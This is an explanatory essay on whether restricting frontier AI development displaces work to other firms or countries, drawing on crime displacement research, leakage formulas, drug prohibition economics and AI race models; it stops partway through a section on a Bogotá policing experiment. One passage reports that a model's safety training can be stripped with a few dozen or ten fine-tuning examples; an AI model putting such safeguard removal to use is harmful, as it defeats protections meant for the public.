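# Displacement and substitution when frontier AI development is restricted

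## What displacement means, and the claim made about AI

Displacement occurs when a restriction causes the activity it targets to move to another place, time, method or group of people. Criminologists have studied it since the 1970s, asking whether better locks or extra patrols prevent burglaries or only send burglars to the next street. Police who raid drug markets and diplomats who negotiate weapons treaties face the same question.

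Displacement now comes up in arguments about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building them. The claim is that if a government or a group of companies limits this work, somebody else will do it, and probably somebody worse.

Limits on AI can apply to development or to access. A development restriction limits the building of models, for example through a legal cap on the size of training runs or a company's decision to pause training. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at the AI company Anthropic, defines a related term, "capability restraint", as the ability to steer and hold back AI development when safety requires it (*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, 2026). An access restriction limits who may use a model that already exists, as when two Anthropic models were withdrawn for 18 days in June 2026. Customers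 who lose a model can look for another the same day, whereas a training project that has to move needs chips, money and staff in its new location.

### The three forms of the claim

The simplest form of the claim concerns rival companies, and Anthropic has written it into its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The third version, which took effect in February 2026, drops that commitment. Anthropic reasons that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the cautious developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy therefore now separates what the whole industry ought to do from what Anthropic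 will do alone. Anthropic aims to meet the industry-wide standard where it can be confident that the other relevant developers are meeting it too. This reasoning suits a company that wants to keep building. Anthropic also says that the situation it describes has not yet arisen.

Why would the work go to someone *less* careful, and not just to someone else? Scott Alexander gave one reason in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a commentary on a 2023 debate about pausing AI: the companies that care most about safety are the likeliest to obey a pause, so a badly enforced one holds back exactly those companies. The economics blogger Nicholas Decker adds a second. Monitoring and delay cost money, and a company can afford them only while it has a lead. If the leaders paused now, Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, expects the trailing companies to catch up and everyone to take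 more risk. (An AI company, Mechanize, sponsored the post; Decker says the views are independent.)

Defenders of a pause have answers to this. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a leading company stop its capability research, move the staff to safety work and products, and resume training if nobody follows. Rivals could then gain only the progress they made before the pause lapsed. Alexander had criticised calls for companies to "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", or SURA, arguing that they damage the world's chances if the race continues anyway. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, grants in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026) that extreme versions could do that, but expects reasonable ones to help on balance even in a continuing race. These writers all argue from incentives, and none of them had a pause by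 a leading developer to observe.

Nora Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) gives the most detailed version of the claim about countries. It assumes that one or more Western countries impose a pause and the rest of the world does not. Belrose predicts that some laboratories inside the pausing countries will go underground and rent training hardware abroad to avoid detection. The researchers who care least about safety will join laboratories headquartered elsewhere, possibly working remotely without moving. Governments outside the pause will court AI investment while they have the chance. These predictions are useful because each concerns a movement of people, money or hardware that somebody could in principle count.

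Governments and companies use a looser version of the claim, in which any domestic rule gives China the advantage. In September 2026 President Trump answered AI executives' calls for a slowdown with such a warning, according to Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War* (2026). *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, collects many earlier examples, including OpenAI's 2025 warning to the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030. Abiri calls the underlying belief the "Regulation Sacrifice" and rejects it. One of the main reasons given is that leads do not last. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, so a country that gives up safety rules for speed gains very little. This is a good argument against deregulating to win but a much weaker one against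 displacement, because the closer the follower is, the sooner it will do the work that the leader forgoes.

Some people who want a pause accept the premise that rivals will carry on. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, concludes that the United States should pause and then try very hard to negotiate an international deal, resuming slowly if China is determined to race. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, starts from the same rivalry but concludes that a pause is infeasible and undesirable, so the premise does not settle the policy by itself.

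The remaining form of the claim is about models that anyone can download. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that severe restrictions on access push people towards unapproved tools and providers outside Western regulation. Activity then moves from places that an auditor can at least partly see to places with hardly any oversight. Gomes limits this prediction to restriction "without governed alternatives", and expects more users to stay inside the system where a government offers monitored cloud services with subsidised access. There is some evidence of movement in the predicted direction in the trade press. In July 2026, PYMNTS's *Trump AI Restrictions Spur Shift Toward Open-Source Models* described American access restrictions as speeding up business interest in open-source alternatives, though this doesn't show that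 businesses have completed a switch.

### Reppetto's five forms

The standard classification, from Thomas Reppetto's 1976 article *Crime Prevention and the Displacement Phenomenon*, sorts displacement by what the offender changes. The AI counterparts illustrate what each form would look like, and several follow Belrose's predictions.

| What changes | In crime | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| Place | A burglar moves to another neighbourhood | A company trains its next model in a country without the limit |
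| Time | A thief works at a different hour | Developers wait out a pause, then train on better chips |
| Target | A car thief leaves new cars with steering locks and takes older ones | A user who loses one model turns to another that the rule does not cover |
| Method | A robber facing a new security screen threatens the cashier with a gun | A laboratory designs a model that falls just outside the legal definition of "frontier" |
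| Type of offence | A pickpocket turns to shoplifting | A group that cannot train a model of its own steals a finished one |

Belrose thinks displacement in time could be the worst of these, though it sounds like the mildest because the pause was meant to cause a delay. If a pause covers model training but not chip development, the computing power a dollar buys keeps doubling, every two and a half years by Belrose's figures. After ten years, or four doublings, the same money buys sixteen times as much computing power, all of it available on the day the pause ends. AI researchers call this a hardware overhang.

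The forms also combine. In *Displacement*, René Hesseling, a researcher at the Dutch Ministry of Justice who reviewed 55 publications on the subject in 1994, gives the example of a burglar who changes neighbourhood, tactics and working hours at once. Hesseling reports that a few criminologists think such combinations may make it impossible to confirm how much displacement there is, or whether there is any. Reppetto's five forms describe an offender who stays active, but much of the AI claim is about a different developer who picks up the work, so the definition at the start includes other people.

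Substitution is the form of displacement in which people switch to a different product, input or weapon that serves the same purpose. It is easy to assume, but it does not always happen. When Germany made motorcyclists wear helmets, a thief without one became conspicuous, and motorcycle thefts fell once fines began in 1980. There was little sign that thieves switched to cars or bicycles, since car thefts rose only slightly and bicycle thefts fell markedly.

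### Why some displacement is not the same as failure

Judging whether displacement has defeated a restriction requires two numbers. The leakage rate is the share of the suppressed activity that reappears outside the restriction, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The risk ratio is how dangerous a unit of the displaced activity is compared with a unit of the activity it replaces. A restriction backfires when displacement leaves total harm higher than it would have been without the restriction. In the simplest case, this happens when the leakage rate times the risk ratio exceeds 1. If a rule stops a hundred hazardous training runs and thirty of them take place elsewhere, those thirty would have to be more than three times as dangerous as the originals for the rule to do net harm. People who make the claim about AI usually assert both a high leakage rate and a high risk ratio, often without separating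 the two.

Two British measures in Hesseling's review show how different the results can be. From January 1971 every new car sold in England had to have a steering lock. The share of new cars stolen fell by a factor of three, but the risk to older cars almost doubled, and the researchers concluded that displacement had offset the gain. The other measure was a set of security screens in 1,300 London post offices. Robbers adapted, mostly by pointing guns at the screen, so displacement certainly occurred. Yet robberies fell from 266 in 1982 to 21 in 1985, because the new method usually failed. (It also put more guns in front of cashiers, which is the sort of thing a risk ratio should capture and a count of robberies does not.)

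Estimating leakage also requires judging whether the restriction caused the movement. After a police campaign in Washington, D.C., reported offences fell by 4,039 in the city and rose by 1,818 in the suburbs. If the whole suburban rise was displaced crime, the leakage rate is 45 percent. The researchers who studied the campaign concluded that there had been no displacement between the two areas, which would make the rate zero. The choice between these figures depends entirely on how one thinks suburban crime would have changed without the campaign, and estimates for AI will depend on the same kind of judgement about what rivals would have built without the restriction.

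A restriction sometimes also reduces the unwanted activity in places or products it did not target, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. In April 1965 New York raised its transit police from 1,219 officers to more than 3,100 and put them on every train and in every station between eight in the evening and four in the morning. Robberies also dropped sharply in the daytime, when the extra officers were off duty, but this effect wore off after about eight months. A similar effect is conceivable in AI because followers copy leaders, for example through distillation, or training a model on the outputs of another. If a leader releases nothing new, followers have less to copy.

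Hesseling concluded from the 55 publications that displacement is not inevitable and is limited where it occurs. *Does crime prevented mean crime displaced?* (2022), a briefing from the European Crime Prevention Network (EUCPN), also describes it as uncommon. This mattered because critics had used displacement to dismiss practical crime prevention altogether. According to the criminologist Barnes, they argued that displacement was inevitable and so only deeper social remedies would work, while the other side put most of its effort into disproving that it was inevitable. However, most of the studies looked for displacement in neighbouring areas or related offences, and only a few tried to measure how much occurred. They would have missed crime that moved further or changed into a form they weren't counting.

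### What frontier AI needs, and what an open release gives away

Training a frontier model takes very large numbers of specialised chips, the electricity to run them, people with rare skills, and data. Computing power, or "compute", is often measured in operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is capable enough to pose a systemic risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers have announced data centres worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and that shortages of data or energy could still slow progress before 2030. It also finds that a growing share of improvement comes from techniques applied after initial training, which a limit on initial training runs would not cover.

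Few countries have all these inputs. Gomes cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that the United States has roughly three quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China about 15 percent. In late 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best models that anyone can download are Chinese and trail the American models by some months.

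Those downloadable models are called open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model on suitable computers. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can cut off a user, watch for misuse or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it can do none of this for copies already made. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control at that point, and that government controls can still work only at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint is a hard-to-replace input that the activity needs and few suppliers make.

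An open model's safeguards can also be removed. Gomes cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute that a few dozen training examples and a few minutes are enough. Closed models have the same weakness wherever the company lets customers retrain them. In 2024, researchers broke the safety training of an OpenAI model with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. But OpenAI can later block this kind of retraining, which the developer of an open model can't do once the model is released.

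Releasing a model's weights does not give others the ability to build the next model. Gomes makes this point about poorer countries, which can run somebody else's model cheaply but lack the means to train one. Open weights are therefore an easy way around a restriction on access, but much less useful for getting around a restriction on development. If the leaders all stopped training, people could keep using and adapting the models that were already public, but somebody would still have to find the chips to train a successor.

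### Why compare AI with drugs and weapons

Under drug control and arms control, people still want the drug and states still want the military advantage, so both have a reason to look for a way around the restriction. For decades, researchers in both fields have tracked where production went when governments suppressed it in one area (drug-policy specialists call this the balloon effect) and what users or armies took up instead. Some of these studies are quasi-experiments, which compare affected and unaffected groups after an event nobody randomised, such as a new law.

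Hesseling found broad agreement that drug dealing is unusually prone to displacement. In one study, dealers on two Amsterdam streets warned one another by radio about undercover officers, changed their corners and hours, and used disguises. Frontier developers have far more money than street dealers and at least as much reason to adapt, so the low average displacement found for burglary and car theft is probably the wrong starting point for AI.

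The comparison is imperfect in several ways. A published model can be copied indefinitely at almost no cost, whereas a dose of heroin is used up. On the other hand, the most advanced chips come from very few factories, while opium poppies grow in many countries. AI is also legal and widely useful, so restricting it gives up benefits that banning a nerve agent does not. Belrose rejects the chemical weapons precedent for that reason, arguing that such a valuable invention will tempt governments far more than gas did and that the race for the atomic bomb is the better guide. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks that slowing AI could prove harder than the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. Unlike a smuggled rifle, a displaced AI model might well help to build its successor.

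## Models of when displacement cancels out a restriction

Climate economists have a formula for the leakage rate because climate policies usually restrict some producers but not others. Murray, McCarl and Lee (2004) derived it in *Estimating Leakage from Forest Carbon Sequestration Programs* for the case where a government closes some forests to logging while loggers elsewhere continue. The same reasoning applies to any good with a market price.

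Suppose that some suppliers must cut their output by one unit. Buyers still want that unit, so the price rises. At the higher price, suppliers outside the restriction produce more and some buyers go without. The price stops rising once the extra output and the abandoned purchases together make up the missing unit. The leakage rate, L, is the part that comes from extra output:

L = e·s / (e·s + d)

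Here e is the supply elasticity of the unrestricted producers, the percentage by which they expand when the price rises by 1 percent. Their share of total output before the restriction is s, so e·s is the percentage they add to the total. The last term, d, is the size of the demand elasticity, the percentage by which buyers cut back for the same price rise. Leakage is zero if other suppliers cannot expand at all, and 100 percent if buyers will pay any price. Ivey Energy Centre's *Leakage and Avoided Emissions from Oil and Gas Production* (2022) applies the same logic to oil that companies leave in the ground.

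Multiplying L by the risk ratio gives the harm that comes back for each unit of harm removed, and the restriction backfires when the product exceeds 1. (Murray and colleagues do the same with carbon. They multiply by the carbon lost per unit of timber cut outside the reserve, divided by the carbon saved per unit inside it.)

In one example, a restriction covers most of an industry, leaving outsiders with 20 percent of output (s = 0.2). Outsiders expand slowly (e = 0.5), and buyers are moderately sensitive to price (d = 0.5). Then e·s is 0.1 and L is 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17. If the displaced activity is three times as dangerous, half of the harm removed comes back. In a second example, outsiders make 60 percent of output (s = 0.6) and expand fast (e = 2), and buyers are less sensitive to price (d = 0.3). L rises to 1.2/1.5, or 0.8. With the same risk ratio of 3, the restriction adds 2.4 units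 of harm for every unit it removes. The break-even risk ratio, 1/L, falls from 6 to 1.25.

Another consequence is that small restrictions leak proportionately more than large ones, because nearly the whole industry remains free to respond and s is close to 1. In an example from Murray and colleagues, the closed forest had supplied a tenth as much timber as the forest that stays open. With both elasticities set at 1, about 47 percent of the carbon benefit leaks away. A pause by a single AI company would also leave nearly the whole industry free to respond.

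Estimates of leakage in real markets cover almost the whole range from zero to 100 percent. For American forest programmes, Murray and colleagues calculate leakage from under 10 percent to over 90 percent, depending on the activity and the region. A presentation for EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, cites a finding that logging elsewhere made up for 84 percent of a cut in federal timber harvests in the Pacific Northwest. Leakage is lower for greenhouse gas limits that bind only some countries, typically 5 to 20 percent in the models that Murray and colleagues reviewed. Estimates can differ widely even for a single product. The Ivey Energy Centre estimates 22.9 percent leakage for a hypothetical oil sands project in Alberta, and cites another analysis of a similar case that estimates 65 percent. These oil estimates differ despite a world price and decades of data, both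 of which AI capability lacks.

The risk ratio can also fall below 1. When the US government paid farmers to retire land, other land coming into production replaced about 20 percent of the retired acres but cancelled only 9 to 14 percent of the environmental benefit, which implies a risk ratio between 0.45 and 0.7. The ratio is also below 1 for Alberta's oil sands, because extracting and burning a barrel from there emits about 0.535 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with 0.43 for a barrel from Wyoming that might replace it. If AI development shifts to a developer who is careless but also behind, the carelessness raises the ratio and the weaker models lower it, though people who worry about displaced AI development usually assume the ratio is well above 1.

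### Where AI departs from the market model

The formula was built for goods like timber, where one supplier's unit can replace another's. AI capability is different because ten weak models do not add up to a strong one. A country could supply a large share of the world's AI services and still be unable to build anything at the frontier. It makes more sense to use a separate leakage rate for each level of capability. L may be close to 1 for routine work that many models can do, but for a capability that only the restricted companies can produce, it starts at zero and rises as others learn to produce it.

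Under an access restriction, e is very large because open-weight models are cheap to copy, so L approaches 1 for every task those models do well. Under a development restriction, e is much lower, at least for a few years.

Unlike timber companies, AI followers copy leaders, so slowing the leader can slow them too, though how much they gain from distillation has to be measured. To include this effect in the formula, suppose each unit of progress that the leader gives up also makes the followers lose k units that they would otherwise have copied. The market makes up part of this loss too, so the leakage rate becomes L − k(1 − L). In the first case above, a k of just 0.2 reduces leakage to zero. In the second, a k of 0.5 only lowers it from 0.8 to 0.7. If k is large enough, the leakage rate turns negative, which is a diffusion of benefits.

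Abiri describes a narrowing gap between American and Chinese systems, but the size of the gap is not enough to determine whether k is high or low. The Chinese laboratories may be catching up quickly because they copy, which would imply a high k, or they might have made the same progress alone, which would imply a low k.

Another effect, through prices, works in the other direction. Murray and colleagues note that when a group of countries burns less fuel, the world price falls and other countries burn more. Likewise, if the largest buyers of AI chips stopped training, chips would get cheaper for developers who continued, unless the restriction also covered chip sales.

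### What enforcement does to the suppliers who remain

The leakage formula assumes that some suppliers are outside the restriction. Drug laws apply to every supplier, and people still supply drugs. In *The Market for Illegal Goods*, Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006) analyze what enforcement achieves in that situation, and their answer depends on the same demand elasticity, d.

In their model, competition keeps the price of a drug equal to the cost of supplying it, including the cost of evading the police, losing shipments and going to prison. More enforcement raises that cost and therefore the price. If d is one-half, a 10 percent rise in price reduces consumption by about 5 percent, so total spending on the drug rises by about 5 percent. Because suppliers' costs equal what buyers spend, the trade absorbs more money and labour than before, even though drug use has fallen. If d is above 1,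 spending falls and the trade shrinks.

Becker and colleagues put d at about one-half for illegal drugs, though they acknowledge that no reliable estimates exist. They calculate that at this value, even if policing is free, a war on drugs is worth fighting only if the harm from drug use is more than twice the value users get from it.

Demand for any one AI model is probably quite elastic, because most users have a cheaper alternative that will do. But governments and companies might pay almost anything for AI as a whole, or for a military advantage that depends on it. If so, a restriction would raise the income of any developer who escaped it. This would be worse than the equivalent effect in drug markets, because an AI company can spend the extra revenue on training its next model.

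Enforcement also changes who the suppliers are. When the United States prohibited alcohol, most legal brewers left the business, and firms better at dodging or bribing the police took over. Scott Alexander fears the same selection effect from a badly enforced AI pause. But Becker and colleagues add that the new firms must have had higher costs, or they would already have dominated the legal trade. This selection raises the risk ratio and lowers e, and it isn't obvious which effect is larger.

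Two of their policy results bear on AI. They argue that a tax on a legal good can reduce consumption by more than the best-enforced ban, because producers who can pay the tax and stay legal have less reason to hide. This holds only if the state punishes the untaxed trade and legality itself does not increase demand much. A tax still leaves some production in place, however, so it is no use if a single training run could be catastrophic. They also advise concentrating enforcement on marginal producers, which tend to be smaller, younger and financially weaker, because their costs determine the price. A pause agreed among the leading AI companies would instead restrict the strongest producers, which may be the right choice if the danger lies in the most capable models, but it would leave the marginal producers free to expand.

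The "iron law of prohibition" holds that tougher enforcement makes prohibited drugs more potent. According to the drug-policy magazine Filter's *Infographic* on the subject, the cannabis activist Richard Cowan coined the phrase in a 1986 article, "How the Narcs Created Crack". AIER, a free-market institute, gives the economist Mark Thornton's explanation that a potent drug takes up less space and is easier to hide, and that penalties based on a shipment's weight work like a tax on bulk.

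Alcohol prohibition is the usual example. By the Cato Institute's figures, the price of beer rose by more than 700 percent and that of strong spirits by 270 percent, so the price of spirits relative to beer fell by more than half. Spirits and fortified wines went from 40 percent of alcohol consumption to almost 90 percent. Drinkers returned to beer and wine after repeal, which suggests that their tastes had not changed. These figures come from an opinion piece, and the institute is a critic of drug prohibition. In a more recent example, *Fentanyl concentrations in unregulated opioids and the blood of drug toxicity decedents* (2025) notes that fentanyl replaced heroin in British Columbia.

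A legal limit on training compute resembles a penalty based on weight because it gives developers a reason to get more capability out of fewer operations. In a list of predictions reprinted by Astral Codex Ten, Nora Belrose expects legal laboratories to build models with fewer parameters and use them more efficiently. An efficient model runs on less hardware, so it is easier to conceal and spread, although, unlike strong liquor, it is not more dangerous to its user. If regulators instead set limits by tested capability, developers would gain no legal advantage from making a dangerous model smaller, though it would still be easier to hide.

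### When a smaller lead makes a race more dangerous

Market models leave out the desire to be first, which is behind much of the claim about AI displacement. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that motive directly. Several teams compete to build a transformative AI. Each has a fixed level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If it doesn't work, the result is a disaster for everyone. The teams have a level of enmity towards each other. At 0 they don't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

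If everyone knows everyone's capability, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. For example, if the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its own safety level to just under 0.3, which gives it a 30 percent chance of a success worth 1. If it stays behind, it has a 60 percent chance of seeing the leader succeed, which is worth 0.5 to it. Both options have an expected value of 0.3, so the second team gains nothing by overtaking. If the lead is halved to 0.15, the leader's safety level falls to 0.3 and the probability of disaster rises from 40 percent to 70 percent.

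In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, more teams usually raise the risk of disaster, and so does more information about capabilities. Suppose enmity is 1 and differences in skill can matter no more than dropping all precautions. With two teams, their formulas give a 50 percent chance of disaster if no team knows any capability, including its own, and 67 percent if all capabilities are public. With five teams, the figures are 80 and 83 percent. These numbers depend on very stark assumptions and are not forecasts. Still, the result about information is a problem for anyone designing a pause, because a pause needs inspections, and inspections reveal who is close behind. Armstrong and colleagues do suggest agreements that would take the teams out of this equilibrium.

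*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) adds the option to wait, which the previous model lacks. Two states gain knowledge of a technology over time, partly by luck, until they master it and can use it without risk. In each period a state can wait, deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying a more capable version improves a state's chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster that hurts both states. The harm from losing is proportional to the enmity between the states, but losing is never as bad as a disaster.

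In this model, a smaller lead can make the race more or less dangerous, depending on the product of enmity and the chance that the less advanced technology works. If the product is very low, both states wait for mastery and there is no risk. When enmity is moderate, or the laggard's technology is too poor to win with, the laggard waits. If it then catches up, both states start to deploy and the risk rises. When enmity is high and the laggard's technology is good enough to have a real chance of winning, the laggard deploys it immediately despite the risk. Catching up then reduces the risk, because the laggard can get the same performance from a version that it understands better.

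The two models give different results because they differ on which developer can cause a disaster. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the leader always wins, so only the leader's precautions matter, and those depend on the size of its lead. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard can deploy first and cause the disaster itself. A restriction that slows only the leading AI developers is therefore harmful in the first model but could help or harm in the second. In both models, greater enmity between developers never makes a race safer.

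Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can raise the overall chance of disaster. In one of their numerical examples, where enmity is low, both states hold back from using the most capable version when each deployment carries a risk of disaster above about 20 percent. When research brings that risk below about 17 percent, they deploy it at every stage of the race, and the overall chance of disaster goes up. These results describe the least dangerous equilibrium in each situation, so real states could do worse.

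Some experimental evidence supports the idea that laggards gamble. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race, and those who were behind tended more strongly to choose the unsafe option. They also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. If people return restraint as readily as recklessness, a leader who visibly slows down might get some restraint in return. But participants in a game are very different from governments or boards of directors, and the experiment is better evidence about the direction of the effect than about its size.

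### The arguments about a pause

These models clarify what the two sides of the pause debate disagree about. One objection to a pause is that developers will catch up afterwards because of the hardware overhang that Belrose describes. In Astral Codex Ten's summary, a sudden jump would replace gradual progress, and engineers would lose the chance to find faults in moderately capable models first.

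The best reply is that developers can catch up after a pause only to the extent that training methods and hardware kept improving during it. New training methods come more slowly when nobody can try them on large models (Alexander expects this effect to be slight), and a pause that also covered chip production would leave less hardware to catch up with. The remaining delay depends on the share of lost time that developers recover. A one-year pause would still delay them by almost eleven months if they recovered 10 percent of the lost time, six months if they recovered half, and just over one month if they recovered 90 percent.

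The timing of a pause also matters. Safety researchers learn more from advanced models than from primitive ones, so extra time just before dangerous AI arrives helps them more than the same amount of time years earlier. This reasoning underlies what Alexander calls the "surgical pause", in which the leader stops as late as possible and for no longer than its lead. If the West is about to build dangerous AI and China is two years behind, the West pauses for just under two years. In principle, a single leading company could do this without anyone else's agreement.

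*Racing to the Precipice* contains almost the same rule. When enmity is 1, the amount of safety a leader can maintain without being overtaken is exactly equal to its lead. When enmity is lower, it can maintain more, because a rival who could overtake it by abandoning precautions would prefer not to. So "no longer than the lead" is the limit in the most hostile case, and a leader with less hostile rivals could stop for longer. It could also stop for longer if followers depend on copying it, because they slow down when it does and a six-month gap takes more than six months to close.

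Critics of a surgical pause object that nobody knows how long the lead is or how near the danger is. Supporters reply that the leader should estimate both conservatively. That was easier to accept in 2023, when Alexander could use a two-year lead as an illustration. The best Chinese models are now some months behind, so a cautious estimate of the lead leaves very little time for a pause, and a leader who overestimates its lead will have no time left for precautions at the end.

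The reply to the objection that work will move to laxer countries is that very few countries could take it in, and most of those depend on the countries that are pausing. Based on the shares of computing power that Gomes cites, s is roughly 0.25 if the United States pauses alone and 0.10 if China joins. If e is 1 and d is 0.5, values chosen only for illustration, L would be 0.33 for an American pause and 0.17 for a joint one. Most versions of the proposal would ban chip exports to countries outside the pause, which would also lower e.

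A defender of the objection can correctly answer that laxity is relative. Silicon Valley may have some of the lightest rules in the world today, but if it paused, every place that hadn't paused would be laxer than Silicon Valley. However, a lax country without chips, power or engineers still couldn't do much frontier development.

Belrose also predicts that laboratories will easily move their work abroad and that pausing countries will be tempted to go to war with those that carry on, but these predictions are hard to reconcile. A government that took AI seriously enough to consider war would surely try sanctions and diplomatic pressure first, and smaller countries that depend on it would find those hard to resist. If the government instead treated AI as an ordinary industry, it might well let the work leave, but it would then have no reason to fight over it.

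China is the exception, since it is neither small nor dependent in the same way. Alexander expects export bans to slow China only a little and Chinese chips to be good enough eventually. In the formula, e therefore starts low and grows every year, so leakage from an American pause could be small in the first year and large by the fifth.

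## Controlled experiments on policing drug markets and crime hot spots

Random assignment makes estimates of leakage much more reliable. If researchers randomly choose which places get extra policing, the other places show how crime would have changed without it. Researchers cannot randomly assign weapons treaties or national drug laws, so the randomised evidence on displacement comes from local policing. Most of it concerns "hot spots", the few corners and blocks where much of a city's crime occurs.

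### Two studies in Jersey City

David Weisburd and Lorraine Green ran an early experiment on drug markets in Jersey City, New Jersey, and reported it in *Policing drug hot spots* (1995). They identified 56 drug hot spots. These made up 4.4 percent of the city's street sections and intersections but accounted for 45 percent of its arrests for selling narcotics, according to a summary by the National Institute of Justice (1996), a research agency of the US Justice Department. They randomly assigned 28 of the hot spots to a new strategy and left the other 28 under the old one.

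In the treated places, narcotics squads first studied the market and met residents and business owners. They then cracked down with the help of housing and liquor-licensing agencies, and afterwards kept up patrols and surveillance. In the control places, the squads continued the largely unsystematic arrests they had been making for years. The experiment therefore compared two kinds of enforcement.

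Weisburd and Green counted emergency calls in the seven months before and the seven months after the programme. Calls about disorder rose by 711 in the control places and by 256 in the treated ones. Some increase was expected because police get more calls in summer. To look for displacement, they drew a two-block zone around every hot spot. Calls about narcotics and "public morals" (prostitution, gambling and liquor violations) fell in the zones around the treated places relative to those around the controls. They concluded that there was little displacement and probably some diffusion of benefits.

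The narcotics result is odd, though, because the new strategy had no consistent effect on narcotics calls inside the hot spots, and it is hard to see how a benefit could spread from places where it did not occur. The National Institute of Justice suggests that the extra police attention led people there to report more of the dealing they saw, which hid a real decline. That is plausible, but the call data can't confirm it. The before-and-after comparison would also have missed dealers who moved away during the crackdown and came back when it ended.

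In 2006, Weisburd and other colleagues published another Jersey City study, this one designed to detect displacement. It was not randomised, and Braga, Turchan and colleagues (2019), in *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime*, class it as a quasi-experiment. Police targeted one drug market and one prostitution market for six months. The researchers observed drug dealing and prostitution directly over nine months, adjusted for citywide trends, and again found a diffusion of benefits. Direct observation avoids the problem of who chooses to call the police, but two sites are very few. The researchers had also planned to include a burglary hot spot, but dropped it because the police did too little there. Burglary would have been a useful contrast because burglars, unlike people selling drugs or sex, don't need customers to be able to find them.

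### Calculating how much crime moved

Bowers and Johnson proposed a simple measure of displacement in 2003, the weighted displacement quotient. It divides the change in a surrounding area by the change in the target area, with both measured relative to a control area. Cahill (2011), in *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement From Public Housing*, gives the formula:

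WDQ = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) / (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

A is the number of offences in the target area, B the number in the surrounding area and C the number in the control area. The subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after.

Suppose that offences fall from 100 to 60 in the target area and rise from 100 to 110 around it, while the control area stays at 1,000. The numerator is 0.11 − 0.10 = 0.01, and the denominator is 0.06 − 0.10 = −0.04. The quotient is therefore −0.25, which means that displacement offset a quarter of the reduction. This corresponds to a leakage rate of 0.25 if the control area is a good indication of what would have happened without the intervention and no offences moved beyond the surrounding area.

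When crime in the target area has fallen relative to the control, a negative quotient indicates displacement and a positive one indicates a diffusion of benefits. A quotient below −1 means that, relative to the control, crime rose more in the surrounding area than it fell in the target area.

The quotient is very sensitive to the number of offences in the control area, even when the numbers in the target and surrounding areas stay the same. If offences in the control area had risen by 10 percent, to 1,100, the surrounding area would only have kept pace with the general trend and the quotient would be zero. If they had fallen by 10 percent, to 900, it would be −0.67.

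Cahill recommends the quotient as a descriptive tool for people who lack the data or training for statistical models, but warns that it does not measure the absolute size of displacement. The quotient also has no margin of error. Cahill applied it to the redevelopment of five public housing sites. The two in Washington, D.C., fairly consistently showed a diffusion of benefits, while the results for the three in Milwaukee were mixed, with some quotients indicating displacement.

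### The Bogotá experiment

A much larger experiment gave a less encouraging result. In 2016 a new mayor of Bogotá wanted more police on the streets with the worst crime. Blattman, Green and colleagues worked with the city to choose the streets at random, starting with 1,919 street segments, each the stretch between two intersections. *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (2021) describes the experiment, and a 2019 working paper, an earlier version with the same title, gives the details.

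For eight months, police patrolled each of 756 street segments for 77 minutes a day more than the usual 92. The city also assigned 201 segments to receive better municipal services, mainly rubbish collection and street light repairs, and 75 segments were in both groups. It hired no extra officers, so the added patrol time came from other streets. But each patrol area had about 130 segments, so those streets each lost only about a minute a day.

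The random draw also determined which untreated streets were near a treated one. The researchers sorted the untreated streets into those within 250 metres of a treated street, those 250 to 500 metres away and those further out. Crime did not differ detectably between the two outer groups, so the researchers combined them into one comparison group to measure displacement within 250 metres.

Streets in the crowded city centre would be close to a treated street under almost any random assignment, and they may have more crime for other reasons. The researchers therefore gave more weight to streets that had been unlikely to end up in their group. They also simulated the assignment many times to see how large a difference chance alone would produce. A simpler analysis without these corrections showed much larger displacement that appeared highly significant.

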